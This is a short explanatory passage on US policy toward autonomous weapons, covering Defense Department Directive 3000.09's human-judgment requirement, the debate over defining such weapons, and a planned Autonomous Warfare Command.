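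American policy does not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each strike. It also calls for realistic testing but sets no maximum error rate for surrendering soldiers or any other protected group.

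The definition of an autonomous weapon matters because the directive's senior-level review applies only to certain weapons that meet it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what the term meant. The Pentagon is also planning a command for these weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that a memo had set deadlines for the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The command's leaders could require the same recognition tests for every weapon before units receive it.
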